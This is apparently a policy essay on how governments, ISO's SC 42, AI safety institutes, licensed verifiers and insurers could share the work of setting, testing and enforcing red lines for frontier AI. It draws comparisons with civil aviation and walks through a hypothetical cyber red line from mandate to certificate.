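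The European experience supports the objection. The Commission delegated the details of the AI Act to standards bodies. Its officials then took an active part in working-group discussions, especially on fundamental rights, evidently because the Commission did not think it could leave those questions to the experts. Hennessy and Mügge report that the Commission regards this involvement as exceptional, and they warn that such interference could damage the standing of European standardisation as a whole.

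Another forum with more political authority would not solve the problem by itself. Governments belong directly to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that has 194 member states according to its *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). But ITU's standards work centres on telecommunications, so it would have to build the expertise to test frontier models.

A limit set by SC 42 could also restrict governments that wanted a stricter one. World Trade Organization rules generally require countries to base their technical regulations on international standards where they exist. If those rules applied to an AI model, a government that set a stricter limit might have to defend it against a trade complaint. SC 42 can avoid this by standardising only the measurement and leaving each government to set its own limit. Two countries with different limits could then still accept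 the same laboratory's results.

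## How the bodies could divide the work

If SC 42 standardises only the measurement, other bodies still have to set the limit, design and run the tests, and act on the results. These jobs need different strengths, so the table splits the work into seven tasks and compares two candidates for each. The ratings are judgements, and the speeds are rough estimates.

| Task | Candidate | Authority | Expertise | Speed | Membership |
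|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what is intolerable | National governments | Can legislate | Rely on advisers | Usually years | One country each |
| | UN General Assembly | Can only recommend | Relies on advisers | Years | 193 states |
| Set the threshold | Regulators, advised by safety institutes | Binding if a law delegates it | Strong in a few countries | Months | One country or the EU |
| | Frontier Model Forum | Members' consent only | Strong | Months | AI developers |
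| Design the test | The Network | None over developers | Strong but uneven | Months | Ten members, without China |
| | MLCommons | None over developers | Strong on benchmarks | Months | Mainly companies and researchers |
| Write the standard | SC 42 | Voluntary until a law adopts it | Strong on procedure, weaker on frontier testing | About three years, less for a specification | 51 voting countries |
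| | CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Legal effect once the EU cites the text | Similar | Years | European standards bodies |
| Certify | Licensed private verifiers | Delegated by a government | Can hire specialists | Weeks to months | Wherever governments accept them |
| | Safety institutes | Depends on national law | Strong in a few countries | Limited by staff | One country or the EU |
| Enforce | Regulators and courts | Can fine or order withdrawal | Rely on testers | Days to years | Their own market |
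| | Insurers | Contracts only | Good on past losses | At each renewal | Insured companies |
| Revise | Technical committee | Annexes only | Strong | Months | Experts its parent body appoints |
| | Treaty conference | The prohibition itself | Relies on advisers | Years | Treaty members |

Governments are best suited to the first and last steps, where authority matters most, and technical bodies to the steps in between. Setting the threshold is the hardest task to assign because it needs both political authority and technical knowledge. The main proposals differ most over who should do it.

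### Companies agree first

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes that developers first agree, through the Frontier Model Forum, on a list of skills, each of which a model would need before it could do something dangerous. For an attack on a power grid, the list might include finding an unknown flaw, writing code to exploit it and moving through a network unnoticed. National or international standards bodies would then turn the list into a formal standard, and companies' safety frameworks would refer to it. Pistillo suggests that the skills could serve as "penultimate redlines", much like the warning levels described earlier.

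Developers hold most of the test results and could start without waiting for an international vote. Their conflict of interest would also be smaller, because they would be defining what a dangerous ability consists of, not how much danger is acceptable. But a company whose model already has one of the skills would still have a reason to leave it off the list. The Forum would also need to consult developers outside its membership, since 17 Chinese companies made a separate set of safety commitments in 2024.

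The United States is already trying a version of this approach through a voluntary commitment on frontier AI, which the White House and several leading AI companies released in October 2026. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it a path towards a self-regulation standard and in many ways a positive step. Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, identifies a general problem with such arrangements, which is that AI providers increasingly set the standards for measuring their own systems. Companies are well placed to draft the list of skills, but a public body should decide which combination of them makes a model too dangerous to release.

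### Standards bodies work with faster partners

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* They concluded that ISO and similar bodies should concentrate on well-established, "trailing-edge" problems and leave "leading-edge" ones to industry consortia and AI safety institutes.

They reason that an AI standard, unlike one for an ordinary product, needs a second layer of detailed specifications that name the benchmarks, tools and settings. A manufacturer can build and test a shipping container from a standard that gives its dimensions and required strength. The upper layer of an AI standard can stay the same for years while the partners keep updating the specifications beneath it.

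Roberts and Ziosi also considered replacing the traditional bodies. This happened with the internet, where the newer Internet Engineering Task Force succeeded and ISO largely failed. But companies needed common internet standards to connect their networks, whereas a developer can sell a model without any common safety test. Safety standards therefore need outside pressure, and governments and certifiers already know how to use ISO standards. Another option was for ISO to rely more on its fast procedures, but Roberts and Ziosi thought these would still be slow compared with AI development and would allow less scrutiny, making it easier for companies to capture the process.

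Their proposal suits a red line on hacking because a simulated network needs new defences every few months, while the rules for reporting a result don't need to change as often. But they studied the case of bias in language models, which they did not design to represent every area. The division also moves important decisions to bodies with fewer members. If SC 42 required "a current test from a recognised institute", the ten members of the Network, rather than the 51 countries that vote in SC 42, would decide how hard the test was. SC 42 could keep some control by stating what every specification must include, such as a minimum number of runs.

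### The Athens proposals and licensed verifiers

According to The Future Society, participants at the Athens Roundtable saw the OECD as essential for shared vocabulary, safety institutes as useful for setting workable thresholds, and ISO and similar bodies as promising for turning red lines into technical requirements. They also suggested that UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law body, could draft model laws for countries to adopt.

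In a separate proposal, governments would license private organisations to check frontier models. A government would set the required safety outcome and the acceptable level of risk. The licensed organisations would write technical criteria for judging whether a company had met these requirements, then test its models. A company that failed could lose its operating licence. Participants cited UL Solutions, which certifies the safety of consumer products, as evidence that private certification can work on a large scale.

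The two proposals have different bodies set the threshold, but governments could combine them. An institute could propose a measurable score and explain the risk it represents, and ministers or a regulator would approve it. This would leave the political choice with people voters can remove.

Letting verifiers write the criteria is riskier. They would compete for customers, and developers would prefer the verifier with the easiest test. Delegation can fail even without competition. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people. Verifiers should therefore use a public test specification, and a government laboratory should repeat some of their tests.

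In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026), Microsoft, a member of the Frontier Model Forum, recommends combining internal testing like its own with independent assessment. It also recommends compulsory government tests before the most advanced models are released. Private verifiers could then concentrate on models similar to those the government has already tested.

Insurers could add financial pressure. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, which would enforce standards because the AI companies' own money would be at stake. This could work for losses the companies can afford to pay, but it would be a weak deterrent against a catastrophe that bankrupted both the companies and the insurer.

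### An agreement between the United States and China

The law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. In the sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audit.

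Whether it is rational for a country to hold back depends heavily on the chance that cheating is discovered. Suppose, with invented values, that two countries each get 3 if both hold back and 1 if they race openly. A country that races secretly while the other holds back gets 5, but if it is discovered, the race becomes open and it gets 1. If the chance of discovery is d, cheating yields 5 − 4d on average, so holding back is better only if d is greater than one half.

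Auditing companies' processes could raise that chance without requiring either country to hand over its models. For example, an inspector might check whether a company obtained approval before a large training run. But a company can follow every step and still produce a model that crosses a red line, so the agreement would also need a common capability test. A deal between two superpowers would also leave out most of the world. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* would give the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. The paper criticises a plan for a coalition of democracies, but those countries would have the same complaint about a two-superpower deal.

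Any such agreement needs a rule for relaxing its limits. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) studied treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, naval forces and the environment, and found that none set specific criteria for ending the treaty entirely. For a hypothetical cap on training compute, Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development. A council of experts could instead decide when to relax the cap, but governments might refuse to join if they thought the council would overrule their own view of the risk. Finke would let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

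Tightening a limit may be more urgent than relaxing it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would require developers to report every quarter on how far they have automated AI research, and to report material changes within four business days. A technical committee could use these reports to decide when a threshold needs an early review.

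### Keeping the bodies consistent

Bodies that divide the work may define the same terms differently. For example, one laboratory might count a hacking test as a success when the model enters a control system, and another only when the model shuts down a pump. Their certificates would then mean different things. SC 42 is updating its terminology standard to cover advanced AI, according to Roberts and Ziosi, and the other bodies could adopt those definitions instead of writing their own.

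People who work in more than one body can also notice conflicts early. MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, have formal liaisons with SC 42. Roberts and Ziosi found that SC 42's relationships with the safety institutes appeared weak, although the institutes write many of the tests it needs. The Network's coordinator could ask SC 42 for a liaison now, before either side has a finished protocol to defend.

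When SC 42 adopts an outside specification, it has to choose between a dated and an undated reference. A dated reference fixes one version, which may soon be too easy to pass. An undated reference always means the latest version, so the institute that maintains the specification can change the requirement without asking the committee. One compromise is a dated reference that expires after 12 months unless the institute confirms that the version still works.

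Countries can then recognise each other's test results. Many already do this for other products by accrediting laboratories under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for laboratory competence. For AI, they would first have to show that competent laboratories get similar scores, which the Network's early exercises often failed to do. If a laboratory then found that a model succeeded in 4% of attacks, a country with a 5% limit could approve it and one with a 2% limit could refuse it, and neither would have to repeat the test.

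World trade rules encourage consistency but do not guarantee it. Governments may depart from international standards that would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate aim. Roberts and Ziosi describe these exceptions as broad and say that national rules diverge in practice. In addition, the trade rules cover goods, whereas a model that customers use over the internet would probably count as a service. So a government that wanted a stricter red line would have several defences against a trade complaint.

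### Shopping for the weakest forum

A developer that can choose between several tests or verifiers is more likely to get a dangerous model approved. Suppose five verifiers each have a 10% chance of wrongly approving such a model, and their errors are independent. A developer that applies to all five has a 41% chance of getting at least one approval. Regulators can reduce this risk by assigning the verifier themselves and requiring developers to disclose every failed application.

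Companies can also choose which standards bodies to put effort into. Some interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that large technology companies place experts in several countries' standards committees, which could help a company gather the 13 votes needed to block a draft in SC 42. Others described OpenAI as largely absent from formal standards work, and Roberts and Ziosi report that such companies prefer faster institutions. If customers accept an industry benchmark, a developer has little reason to spend years on a stricter ISO text.

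A government that wants a weak rule can also send the subject to a forum where a single country can block agreement, or to one that can only make recommendations. The United States and China may sincerely prefer different forums, but as long as they disagree, either can reject a rule on the grounds that it came from the wrong forum.

Countries that do agree could keep a public register naming one accepted test specification for each red line, and their regulators would reject certificates based on any other. This would stop a developer from using an easier test to enter those countries' markets, though it would not force other countries to join.

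### What civil aviation can teach

Civil aviation has a treaty body that relies on outside technical standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency created by the 1944 Chicago Convention, has 193 member states, including the United States and China. It requires large airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. ICAO sets out how the equipment must perform, and two specialist bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, write the detailed specifications. National authorities then approve equipment that meets them.

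Other countries must recognise an aircraft's airworthiness certificate if the issuing state's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. A state that departs from an ICAO standard has to report the difference. ICAO audits how well states supervise aviation but doesn't certify aircraft itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a similar role for an international AI agency, which would harmonise and monitor national rules.

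The comparison with aviation fails in important ways, because a country can refuse to let an airliner land, but model weights can cross a border as a file. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that algorithms and data are easy to copy, while the computing hardware for large-scale AI is physical and easier to detect and control. Inspectors could therefore monitor large data centres, but this would not help with small models that people have already downloaded.

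Aviation also changes much more slowly than AI. In July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction instead of the opposite instruction from its collision-avoidance equipment. An improved specification came out in 2008, and ICAO gave airlines until January 2017 to upgrade existing equipment. An AI developer may replace its best model several times in a year. AI governance can copy aviation's division of labour, but it needs to revise its standards much faster.

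### A cyber red line from mandate to certificate

Suppose 12 governments want to prohibit the unrestricted release of any AI agent that can take over a defended industrial network without human help. They start work in January 2027 and try to announce the prohibition at the Geneva summit in June.

| Step | Who does it | Dates | Duration | Risk of stalling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on the prohibition and name the drafters | 12 governments | January–June 2027 | 6 months | Moderate |
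| Set the threshold | Governments, advised by their institutes | July–December 2027 | 6 months | **Highest** |
| Build the test and compare laboratories | Four safety institutes | July 2027–June 2028 | 12 months | Moderate |
| Publish the protocol as a specification | SC 42 | July–December 2028 | 6 months | Moderate |
| Pass laws and license verifiers | Each government | January 2028–June 2029 | 18 months | High |
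| Test and certify the first model | A licensed verifier | July–September 2029 | 3 months | Low |

The route takes 33 months. It would take 51 if each step had to wait for the one before.

The governments might decide that a developer must show, with 95% confidence, that its model takes over the test network in fewer than 5% of attempts. By the 3/n rule, this requires about 60 independent attempts without a takeover. The four institutes would build the network, add active defenders and run the same models to see how far their results differed. SC 42 could then adopt the protocol as a publicly available specification, if enough countries that had no part in the drafting voted for it.

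The work would most likely stall over the threshold, because twelve governments would struggle to agree on a public figure based on secrets they could not share with each other. Governments use hacking for espionage and may not want to reveal which abilities worry them. The United States already keeps its own threshold secret. *Check Before Launch*, a proposal from the American think tank Third Way, would require evaluators to consult agencies whose classified information might affect whether a model is safe to release.

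If legislators waited for the threshold, a one-year delay in setting it would move the first certificate to September 2030. They could avoid this by passing the prohibition first and letting a regulator add the threshold later. The institutes could build the test in the meantime, because its design does not depend on the exact threshold.

Governments may need to act before any certificate exists, and recent events show that they can. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models that month and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. Third Way wants decisions to block or release a model to be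 time-limited and, where possible, reversible. In this example, governments with suitable emergency powers could base such decisions on the institutes' protocol from mid-2028, a year before the new laws and verifiers were ready.
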